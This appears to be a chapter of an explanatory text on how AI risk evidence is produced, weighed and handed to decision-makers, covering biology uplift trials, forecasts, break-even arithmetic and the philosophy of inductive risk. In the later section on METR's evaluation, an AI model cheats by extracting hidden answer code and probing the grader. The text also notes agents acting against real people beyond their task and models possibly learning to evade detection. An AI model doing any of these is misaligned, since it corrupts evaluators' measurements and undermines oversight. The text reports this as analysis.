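More realistic tests cost more. A primer from the Carnegie Endowment (2024) ranks tests of whether a model helps people make biological weapons. In the ideal experiment, determined novices would try to make and release a weapon, some with the model's help and some without, but nobody could allow this. A laboratory trial with a harmless substitute comes closest. Researchers can also have a human expert play the part of a future model in a chat window, to learn which steps novices most need help with. The cheapest tests ask the model questions about biology. Answering questions is easier than guiding somebody through laboratory work, so a model that fails is probably not dangerous, though passing does not show that a model is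 dangerous.

Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly. These results meant it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but they did not make a strong case that the risk was high.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a relatively expensive trial. In 2025 a nonprofit called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks and the materials for a set of laboratory tasks, with few instructions. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The three most important tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. All three were completed by 6.6% of participants with the internet alone and 5.2% of those who also had AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the groups were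 about equal in size, that was five people and four people. The result is evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but a trial with so few successes could miss a moderate effect, and it has little bearing on later models. Even so, it was better evidence than most. According to *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an update from October 2025, many studies of AI and biological weapons lack peer review or independent replication.

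### How likely the harm is

Somebody has to estimate how often a capability would lead to harm before a test result can inform a decision. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with good forecasting records. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments.

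Most of the experts did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025. The risk the experts had treated as hypothetical was therefore, by their own figures, already the current risk.

Forecasters had underestimated how soon AI would answer a virologist's questions well, but they overestimated how much it would help a beginner in the laboratory. Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict Active Site's results before they came in. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would succeed with the internet alone and 27% with both the internet and AI. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%, and those of people with strong forecasting records were the most accurate, although the groups were small.

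The forecasters also disagreed widely. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, but the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After they had seen the trial results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2%. The estimates also moved closer together, though some of the agreement may be imitation, because the forecasters had by then seen one another's answers. A year without an outbreak would be consistent with every estimate in the range. Nobody can determine from a forecast alone whether a 0.3% chance is tolerable.

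### Comparing options

The 2025 survey also compared responses to the risk. When experts imagined that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, their median estimate of the risk rose from 0.3% to 1.25% a year. It fell to 0.4% if developers kept their most advanced models closed and protected them against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules), and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the risk added by AI.

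The comparison leaves out what the measures would cost and who would pay. An adviser could still pass it to a minister as conditional advice: "If you want to keep the risk near its old level even after AI has made novices capable, experts expect these measures together to do that." A minister who dislikes closed models can then ask how much protection the other measures would provide without them.

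A comparison of options can easily become a recommendation. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund set out three courses the company could have taken. It could have kept the commitment and paused, and so fallen behind its competitors. It could have kept the commitment and used an existing escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate the risk that its models added. Or it could have dropped the commitment, explained why and added other measures. Williams and Freund then write that the last option "seems preferable".

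Williams and Freund may be right, but their preference depends on how bad it would be for Anthropic to fall behind, and people disagree about that. They also suggest that the company could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before it released its most capable models. The list of three omits these stronger versions of the course they prefer.

### Agreeing on the response before the result

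Most safety frameworks contain if-then commitments. Under these, the developer agrees in advance that if a model has capability X, it will have safeguards Y in place or delay the model. In the Carnegie Endowment's example, X is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then offer the model only where a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. Researchers usually test for something easier than the real task, so the developer can leave a margin and act once the tests suggest that the model is close to having X.

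People who disagree about the future can still agree on such a rule. Someone who expects dangerous models next year expects the rule to require safeguards then, while someone who thinks they will never arrive expects it to require little more than some tests. Researchers have to define X precisely enough to test for it, but whether X should call for Y depends on the costs and benefits. The primer assumes, for the sake of the example, that the benefits outweigh the costs.

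In 2024, Transformer reported a similar proposal for governments, a blueprint that would map conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to "candidate policy responses". Legislators would still have to choose a response, whereas a company that adopts an if-then commitment has already chosen its response.

Anthropic had used if-then commitments since 2023, and its 2026 review reported that the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but its researchers could not be sure whether they had crossed it. The company applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but because of its doubts it had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to do the same. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic also argued that very burdensome consequences gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached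 a threshold. Companies adopt if-then commitments partly to avoid arguments about policy once the results are in. If the results are unclear, people who want a particular policy have a reason to dispute the researchers' findings instead.

### Arguing that a system is safe enough

A safety case goes further than an evaluation, because its writers argue that the evidence is good enough to put a system into use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", which must make a valid case that the system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. The practice began in the nuclear industry in 1965 and has spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Engineers keep the document up to date from the start of development until they decommission the system.

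The company in the release example might claim that novices will get no more help from its model than from a search engine. It would support this with narrower claims, such as that its filter blocks nearly all dangerous requests and that staff quickly notice and ban people who keep trying. Each claim needs its own evidence. A reviewer who finds that bans take a week can point to the part of the argument that has failed and say what would repair it. This is much harder if the company gives only a general assurance that it has tested its model thoroughly.

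Much of the published work on safety cases for AI still shows how one might be written. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites a 2025 "example" about safeguards against misuse, a "template" for arguing that a model cannot carry out cyberattacks, and a "sketch" of a case about AI control.

Anthropic has committed to publishing its new Risk Reports every three to six months. They explain how a model's capabilities, possible misuses and safeguards fit together, and assess the overall risk. But a company can publish a report that finds the risk too high and release the model anyway. Under its earlier rules, Anthropic promised that once a model could fully automate the work of a junior researcher, the company would make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. According to Williams and Freund, it no longer makes that promise.

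The writer of a safety case needs someone else to say what counts as safe enough. A safety case also applies only to the use it was written for, so one that covers a chatbot for vetted biologists would not cover the same chatbot if it were open to everyone.

### Checking whether people keep a rule

Technical AI governance is a research field that builds tools for making, checking and enforcing decisions about AI. Reuel and Bucknall separate it from safety research because it does not aim directly at making AI systems safer. Its open problems include verifying where a chip is and what it is computing, what data a developer used to train a model, and whether an audit was sound. Reuel and Bucknall describe these problems without judging whether the policies that need the tools are desirable.

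Some rules were made before the tools to check compliance existed. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, pointed out that nobody had a method for verifying whether a large model was being trained. Chips that report or limit their own computations might one day provide one. A researcher can report this gap without recommending that the EU drop the rule. Legislators could respond by funding the missing research, sending inspectors to data centres, or accepting that for now the rule depends on companies' honesty.

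Watermarks, signals in AI-generated content that software can detect but people cannot, have a similar weakness. In an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) write that watermarks can help trace such content, but that people can remove, forge or degrade them by fairly simple means. A law requiring watermarks would therefore help identify the output of companies that obey it but do little against a determined forger. Some tools also have uses their makers did not intend. Reuel and Bucknall warn that hardware for monitoring the largest AI projects could let somebody spy on people who use the same chips for legitimate purposes.

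### The release decision in numbers

The company that can release its model now or wait three months needs several of these products at once. Let p be the probability of serious harm if it releases the model now, H the cost of that harm, D the cost of delay, and r the share of the risk that delay removes. Releasing now has an expected cost of pH. Delay costs D for certain and leaves a share 1 − r of the risk in place, so its expected cost is D + (1 − r)pH. Delay is better when

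D + (1 − r)pH < pH.

Subtracting (1 − r)pH from both sides gives D < rpH, so delay is better when

p > D / (rH).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, at which releasing now and delaying have the same expected cost. Suppose that delay would cost $40 million, the harm would cost $2,000 million and the new safeguards would remove half the risk. The break-even probability is then 40 / (0.5 × 2,000), or 4%. At a 1% chance of harm, the expected cost is $20 million for releasing now and $50 million (40 + 10) for delaying. At 10%, it is $200 million for releasing now and $140 million (40 + 100) for delaying.

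Researchers estimate p and r. They can base p on the test with novices and on the judgement of forecasters with a good record. To estimate r, they need to know how well the new safeguards work and what attackers could do instead. Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers still get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. The AI Security Institute has found that recent open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the same holds in biology, the company could spend three months on safeguards that hold novices back for only a few more months, until they can download an open-weight model that gives similar help.

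Policy advisers set out the options and check whether they are feasible. They find out whether engineers can finish the safeguards in three months and whether contracts with customers allow a delay. They also look for options that the researchers did not consider, as an honest broker would.

The decision-maker supplies or approves the weights D and H. Accountants can estimate the lost sales, but not how much the company should care about a competitor's head start or the benefits its customers miss. H is even harder to set, because it may include deaths. A researcher who enters 10,000 for H without consulting the decision-maker lowers the break-even probability to 0.8% and has nearly made the decision herself. She can avoid this by leaving H blank and calculating the value at which the choice changes. If p is 5%, delay is better when H exceeds 40 / (0.5 × 0.05), or 1,600. She can then tell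 the chief executive, "If you think this harm would be worse than losing $1.6 billion, delay is the better choice."

Even that advice relies on expected costs, by which a 1% chance of losing $10 billion is no worse than a certain loss of $100 million. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost $10 billion may want to be more cautious.

### Why an estimate of 1% to 10% may not be enough

Suppose the researchers report that p lies somewhere between 1% and 10%. Whether that is precise enough depends on H.

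| Cost of the harm, H ($ million) | Break-even probability | Better option if p is 1% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20% | Release now |
| 2,000 | 4% | Depends on where p lies in the range |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | Delay |

Researchers need some idea of a chief executive's weights before they can tell whether to refine their estimate. She can decide from the current estimate if she puts H at 400 or 10,000, but not if she puts it at 2,000.

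She could take the middle of the range, 5.5%, at which release costs 110 and delay costs 95. But this assumes that low and high values are equally likely, and the researchers have not said so. If four-fifths of them estimate 2% and the rest estimate 10%, their average is 3.6%, which favours release.

A further test helps only if some possible result would change her choice. Suppose p is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. Without more evidence she would delay, at an expected cost of 95. If a test revealed the true value, she would release at 1%, at a cost of 20, and delay at 10%, at a cost of 140. The average is 80, so the test is worth up to 15. Now suppose p stays at 5.5% and a different test would reveal whether r is 0.2 or 0.8, which are equally likely. She would release at 0.2, at a cost of 110, and delay at 0.8, at a cost of 62. The average is 86, so this test is worth up to 9. With these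 numbers, she gains more from learning about p if both tests cost the same.

The best evidence on p would come from a laboratory trial that covered the practical steps missing from the company's own test. But Active Site's trial lasted eight weeks, more than half of the proposed delay, and Anthropic found that more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A quick attempt to break a prototype of the new safeguards might therefore be the better choice, even though it measures r rather than p. Tests can also be dangerous. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken actions against real people that were not part of their task. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and announced on 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), that it could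 resume most of its evaluation work.

Before paying for a trial, the company can ask its forecasters what they would conclude from each possible result. Parry and colleagues did this for a repeat of the Active Site study. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without it, the median estimate of outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. Suppose an equally striking result would raise the company's p by the same factor. An estimate of 1% would rise to a little over 2%, still below the 4% break-even, so the result would not change the company's choice. An estimate of 3% would rise to 7% and reverse the choice.

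### What gets lost in the handover

Somebody usually shortens a technical report before a decision-maker reads it. The evaluator METR, for example, measures an AI model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. It estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a post for METR (2026), one of the researchers behind the measure listed common misreadings and admitted to having no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Many readers ignore the interval. Some also think that the model can work alone for that long, or that a manager can hand it any shorter task, although some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. The measure mostly covers software and research tasks, and time horizons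 were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require operating a computer by sight.

The number can also change. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. A minister can learn very little from "4 hours 49 minutes" if the adviser leaves out the interval, the kind of task or the date.

Emphasis can mislead even when every fact is accurate. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* led with the AI Security Institute's main finding and mentioned the absence of defenders lower down. Tom Quinn, reporting on the same tests for the news site Digit, began by saying it was still unclear whether the model was a fundamental threat. Both reports fit the evidence, but a minister who read only their openings would get a different impression from each.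 The argument over whether Anthropic had exaggerated went on long enough for Epoch AI to compile all the public evidence it could find on the model's cyber abilities.

In the release example, a researcher might write "1% to 10%" and an adviser might shorten it to "about 5%". The chief executive would then learn that delay costs less than release at 5% (90 against 100), but not that release costs less at 1% (20 against 50).

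Researchers can do more damage by omitting an option than by omitting a range. Suppose the company could release the model to vetted customers first, at a cost of $10 million, and this would remove 40% of the risk. The expected cost, in millions of dollars, would be 10 + 0.6pH. With H at 2,000, that is 70 at p = 5%, less than either of the other options, and this option is the cheapest of the three whenever p is between 1.25% and 15%, which is nearly all of the researchers' range. If the researchers left it out, the company could pay for months of further tests to choose between releasing and delaying, even though a better option was available from the start.

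Researchers can reduce these losses by putting the caveat in the same sentence as the number, so that anyone who copies one is likely to copy the other. They can also check the adviser's summary before it reaches the decision-maker. The adviser can show the break-even probability for several values of H, and list the options the team rejected and why, so that others can challenge the list. Wider access also helps. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with its regular-clearance staff, who could notice if the public version left out something important.

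For the release decision, a good handover could be this short: "We put the chance of serious harm at 1% to 10% if the model is released now. Our test left out steps that need practical skill. We think the new safeguards would halve the risk, but nobody has tried to break them yet. If the harm would cost $2 billion and a delay $40 million, delaying is better than releasing now when the chance of harm is above 4%, but releasing to vetted customers first is better than either when the chance is between 1.25% and 15%."

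## Can a safety assessment avoid value judgements?

In the release decision, the researchers estimated the probability of harm and the chief executive judged how bad the harm would be. This arrangement assumes that researchers can estimate the probability without first judging the severity themselves. Many philosophers of science doubt that they can, and reject the value-free ideal, the view that moral and political values should play no part in justifying a scientific finding.

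### The argument from inductive risk

By the 1950s, critics of the value-free ideal had pointed out that scientists choose which problems to study and bring their own preferences into the laboratory. Defenders could answer, much as Weber had, that choosing a problem comes before the science starts and that prejudices are faults to correct. The philosopher Richard Rudner thought there was a better argument against the ideal. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), he tried to show that value judgements are part of scientific method itself.

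1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain.
3. Scientists therefore have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
4. How bad a mistake would be is an ethical question, so scientists make value judgements as part of their work.

Rudner compared two inspectors. One has to decide whether a drug is free of a lethal dose of poison, and the other whether a batch of belt buckles is sound. The drug inspector should demand much stronger evidence. Let q be the probability that the batch is good, A the cost of accepting a bad batch and R the cost of rejecting a good one. Accepting has the lower expected cost when (1 − q)A < qR, which means

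q > A / (A + R).

If passing a poisonous batch is 999 times as bad as discarding a good one, the drug inspector needs to be 99.9% sure that a batch is safe before passing it. If sending out faulty buckles is four times as bad as scrapping good ones, the buckle inspector needs to be only 80% sure that they are sound. This is the same reasoning as for the break-even probability, but here it governs what the inspector may report as well as what the firm should do.

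Scientists make a similar choice when they pick a significance level. At the usual 5% level, they accept that when there is no effect, they will announce one 5% of the time. Rudner quoted a textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the common levels. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had been that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had asked how sure they ought to be.

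### Reporting probabilities instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, denied the premise that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. Suppose a laboratory tests a sample of polio vaccine and finds no active virus. A doctor wants to give the vaccine to children, and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The vet can reasonably go ahead with less confidence than the doctor. If the laboratory declares the batch safe or unsafe, it imposes one standard on both, and a standard strict enough for the doctor would be too strict for the vet. The laboratory should instead give both of them the probability that the batch is free of active virus and let each weigh the consequences.

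Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 3% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 3%, and so has already judged the evidence for that figure to be good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. Someone who is willing to bet at 4 to 1 that the ice on a lake is thick enough to skate on shows how confident she is, without first having to establish any fact about her own confidence.

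This works better for a skater than for an adviser. The adviser has to write down a number, knowing that a minister will act on it, and decide whether the calculation behind it is good enough to send. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics were right to fault Rudner's original argument, but argues that its conclusion still holds for policy advisers, partly by appealing to the difference between private and public decisions. Hatchwell, in *Individual values and inductive risk*, has since defended Jeffrey in a new way, drawing on theories of rational belief, so the dispute is still open.

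Jeffrey acknowledged that he had no satisfactory theory of how to assign the probabilities, and that physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without saying how probable they are. He thought such problems might be fatal to his own picture of science but would not rescue Rudner's. He showed that an assessor can often decline to give a verdict, but not that she can calculate the probability without making value judgements.

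### Choices made before the result

In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Heather Douglas argues that a safety assessor cannot avoid value judgements. Her main example is a 1978 study in which researchers gave rats one of three doses of dioxin, or none, for two years, then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next 14 years, three other groups re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer.

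A pathologist studying the effects of dioxin has to classify each doubtful slide as showing either a tumour or healthy tissue. If she classifies too many tumours as healthy tissue, dioxin will look safer than it is and regulators may allow too much of it. If she makes the opposite mistake too often, they may impose costly rules unnecessarily. In the 1990s, opponents of strict limits used an industry-sponsored re-examination of the slides to weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

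Douglas's example restores the premise that Jeffrey denied. The scientists may report only a probability at the end, but they have already accepted or rejected a small hypothesis about every slide. They could try to estimate how often they misread slides and carry that uncertainty through to the final result, but Douglas replies that they often cannot know the error rate. Epidemiologists, for example, rely on death certificates, which are unreliable for some rare cancers by an unknown margin. Even scientists who do estimate an error rate still have to judge whether the estimate is good enough.

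She does not allow values to replace evidence. Wanting dioxin to be harmless is no reason to think that it is. She also accepts that values have little or no role when the uncertainty is tiny or nobody could have foreseen the consequences of a mistake. When the consequences are foreseeable, scientists who follow a convention without considering those consequences still trade one error against the other. Rudner had also made this point, and concluded that scientists become more objective by stating the value judgements they make.

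The dioxin case also suggests a partial remedy. Because the slides survived, other people could reread them, and regulators could see how much the estimate depended on who read them. Every group still had to make judgements about doubtful tissue, but nobody had to take the first group's judgements on trust.

### Hedging until little doubt remains

The philosopher Gregor Betz defends value-free advice differently, arguing that scientists can weaken their claims until the evidence establishes them beyond reasonable doubt. For example, "Novices with this model did no better in our test, which could have missed a moderate effect" is much less likely to be wrong than "This model does not help novices". Unlike Jeffrey, Betz does not insist on a probability. Scientists who cannot justify one can give a range, an order of magnitude or a conditional statement instead. Betz takes the climate panel's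 guidance on uncertainty as his model because it calls for a less precise kind of statement when the evidence does not support a more precise one.

He thus attacks two of Rudner's premises. He argues that scientists need not accept the uncertain hypotheses policymakers ask about, and that the hedged claims they do accept are certain enough that only an unreasonable sceptic would doubt them. In *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, Stephen John replies that the panel must still "translate" its claims, and that the argument from inductive risk still applies to its work.

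The phrase "beyond reasonable doubt" gives the critics some support. Criminal courts demand that much proof because they think it worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. A scientist who adopts the standard may also be adopting a view about which errors are worse. This hardly matters for a well-hedged test result, which the scientist could report under almost any such view. It matters more in a summary, because an adviser who never stops hedging gives the minister nothing to act on.

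Betz and Jeffrey have therefore shown that assessors can leave many of the most consequential value judgements to others, but not that they can avoid all value judgements. Two AI results from 2026 show where some of the remaining ones arise.

### A trial with no significant difference

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the Active Site trial described earlier, in which 5.2% of the novices with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Because the group with AI did slightly worse, no choice of significance level would have made this result evidence that AI helped. But concluding that AI gave no meaningful help involves a value judgement.

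The researchers had planned a trial with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the effect they expected. They had assumed that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. Far fewer succeeded, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 64% chance of missing it. A chief executive who treats "no significant difference" as good enough to release a model accepts this imbalance between false alarms and misses, although nobody chose it.

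Researchers can design a better trial once someone has said which errors to tolerate. If s₁ and s₂ are the success rates without and with AI, a standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)] / (s₂ − s₁)².

Here z₁ rises as the researchers tolerate fewer false alarms, and z₂ rises as they tolerate fewer misses. Doubling the odds would raise success from 6.6% to about 12.3%. To miss that effect only 10% of the time, with false alarms at 5%, the researchers would need about 440 people in each group. If they tolerated false alarms 20% of the time instead, they would need about 230. Anyone choosing between these designs has to weigh the cost of a larger trial and how much worse it is to miss a real danger than to raise a false alarm.

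Hong and colleagues also combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), and put the chance of some positive effect at 85.5%. Participants with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The team had not planned the combined analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Still, an adviser could honestly write either "AI made no significant difference" or "AI probably helped somewhat and may have more than doubled success on a task". The trial's abstract reports both findings.

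The choice of whom to count also affected the result. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it. The p-value was 0.059, just short of statistical significance. When the researchers counted only people who had attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the p-value fell to 0.025. Including everyone measures the effect of giving people access to AI. Those who kept attending may better represent a determined attacker, but excluding the others makes the comparison less reliable.

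The team also cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure, because it could supply only small volumes of one of the materials. The researchers did this before they knew who had been using AI, so they could not have done it to favour one result. They had registered their main outcome before the trial began, and they found that other versions of the combined model gave broadly similar overall estimates. These precautions let a reader see which choices affected the result, although the choices still involve value judgements.

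### Three figures for one model

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In others it hid code in its early submissions to find out how METR would test the final one. The time horizon estimate depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts.

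| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Each way of scoring an attempt in which the model cheats has a drawback. Counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, even though it sounds like the neutral choice. METR did not consider any of the three resulting figures robust.

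METR published all of the estimates and left readers to choose between them. Some readers can choose without weighing any errors, because they have different questions in mind. A manager who wants to hand work to the model should count cheating as failure, since she cannot use a faked result. A security team might care more about the cheating itself, which no time horizon measures. But for an official deciding whether the model is dangerous enough to restrict, the estimates are all uncertain answers to the same question. She risks missing a danger if she relies on 11.3 hours, and restricting the model needlessly if she relies on 270.

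Readers with a stake in the result can also pick the figure that suits them. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. A company reassuring its customers would quote the first figure, and a campaigner for stricter rules would quote the second.

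Readers cannot undo the choices METR made before it calculated anything. METR had to define cheating, and it thinks the wording of its tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. Besides reporting the three figures, METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks, and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. METR was accepting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence, as Rudner said scientists do. Jeffrey would have preferred a probability, but a company that wants to know whether a model has crossed a threshold needs a yes-or-no answer.

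### How much evidence a policy needs

Governments also have to decide how much evidence is enough. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and wrote that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". The same year Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors argued that if governments pursue "highly committal" policies, the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard". They wanted more research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. They also proposed the blueprint described earlier, which would match conditions to candidate policies. Their caution is reasonable, since a law aimed at the wrong danger can deprive people of useful technology without making anyone safer.

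Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks, because the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company patched the problem but never published a report on it. Some harms are also much harder to measure than others, and the statistics show no sign of an unprecedented disaster before it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

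METR's report contains a similar warning. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour had been detected, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. A government that waited for more incidents before acting might then delay most in the most dangerous situation.

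Casper and colleagues also point to the industry's influence on research. They compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries' campaigns to delay regulation. But industry funding does not have to determine a study's result. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial by Hong and colleagues, but it had no authority over the design, and the people who assessed the results did not know which participants had used AI.

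The paper ends with a quotation from S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who said that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" is too strong, because a demand for strong evidence protects patients in Rudner's drug example, where the drug is held up until the inspector shows that it is safe. The opponents of SB 1047 wanted evidence that AI models were dangerous, and an equally high standard there would hold up the law. The effect of demanding proof therefore depends on who has to prove what.

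The two sides are closer than the quotations suggest. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation, which restricts what developers may do with their systems, but they think it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring companies to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Their 15 proposals for AI, all meant to produce the missing evidence, include registering the most advanced models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

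Bommasani and his co-authors had asked for a high standard of evidence only for highly committal policies. In 2025 he and a larger group recommended that governments encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, and protect outside researchers from legal action. They also acknowledged that industries had used appeals to evidence to justify inaction.

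Casper and colleagues also alleged that five of the 17 original authors had ties to AI businesses that the article did not disclose. Its publishers later added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without saying what they were. Readers were entitled to know about these ties, but the ties do not show that the article's argument is wrong.

The remaining disagreement is partly about how much to burden developers. Casper and colleagues would use thresholds of computing power or cost to decide which developers must register, and call the risk of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible". Bommasani's group warns against relying on such thresholds alone and wants disclosure rules to be proportionate. A small developer might not find the paperwork negligible. It is harder to agree on whether to impose burdensome restrictions while the evidence is still unclear, a problem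 that the *International AI Safety Report* calls the "evidence dilemma". Better evidence would help, but until then, people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether it would be worse to restrict AI unnecessarily or to act too late.

### Who should set the acceptable risk

Hong and colleagues observe that there is no consensus on how much help to a novice counts as meaningful. Without one, researchers interpreting a trial will end up using their own standard. METR avoided this with GPT-5.6 Sol by applying OpenAI's safety framework, and judged that the model did not reach its "Critical" level for self-improvement. METR therefore did not have to decide how much risk was acceptable, but the standard was written by OpenAI, which had a commercial interest in the answer.

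A company that sets its own threshold has a reason to set it too high. In the release example, the break-even probability was 4% when the harm cost $2,000 million. The company would pay for the delay, but strangers would bear most of the harm. If the company counted only the tenth of the harm that fell on itself, $200 million, its break-even probability would rise to 40%. Its executives could be careful and honest by their own standards and still accept ten times as much risk as they would if the company bore the whole loss.

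In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung discuss who should decide how much AI risk is too much. A risk threshold states that limit directly, for instance by limiting how far a model may raise the chance of a cyberattack that causes a given amount of damage. A capability threshold names an ability that would make a model too dangerous without further safeguards. They consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to apply, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. For now, they advise companies to set risk thresholds, use them to work out capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They consider regulators the most legitimate people to define risk thresholds in the end.

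It seems right for governments to decide how much risk to accept when harms could spread well beyond a company's customers, because people who never agreed to the risk can at least vote for the government that accepts it. But regulators may be biased towards caution, because the public is more likely to blame them for allowing a disaster than for delaying a useful product. They also know less about the systems than the developers do. A legislature could set the general level of acceptable risk and let a regulator, advised by researchers, turn it into tests.

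Researchers would still have to make judgements. Douglas doubts that outsiders could weigh the consequences of every choice within a study, and a regulator could hardly review every doubtful slide or suspected case of cheating. The regulator could write guidelines for common choices, as the Red Book's committee recommended, and require researchers to report any other choice that changes whether a model passes.

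The threshold also has to specify how sure the assessor must be. Suppose a regulator decides that a model may not more than double a novice's chance of success at a laboratory task. The models of mid-2025 would pass on the trial's best estimate, 1.42, but fail on the upper end of the interval, 2.62. If the regulator has not said which figure counts, the researchers who write the report will have to decide.

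## How do governments and international panels divide the work?

Whoever sets a limit on acceptable risk needs somebody to report whether a model has crossed it. Since 2023 governments have created several bodies to report on AI. None of them can make policy or stop a release, and they differ mainly in how much control governments have over their work.

| Body | Who writes | Governments' hold over the work | Who decides |
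|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Its staff | It is part of a ministry | Ministers on policy, developers on releases |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Its staff | It is part of the Commerce Department | Officials and Congress on policy, developers on releases |
| International AI Safety Report | More than 30 writers under a chair | Nominees of over 30 countries and organisations comment on a draft | Each government for itself |
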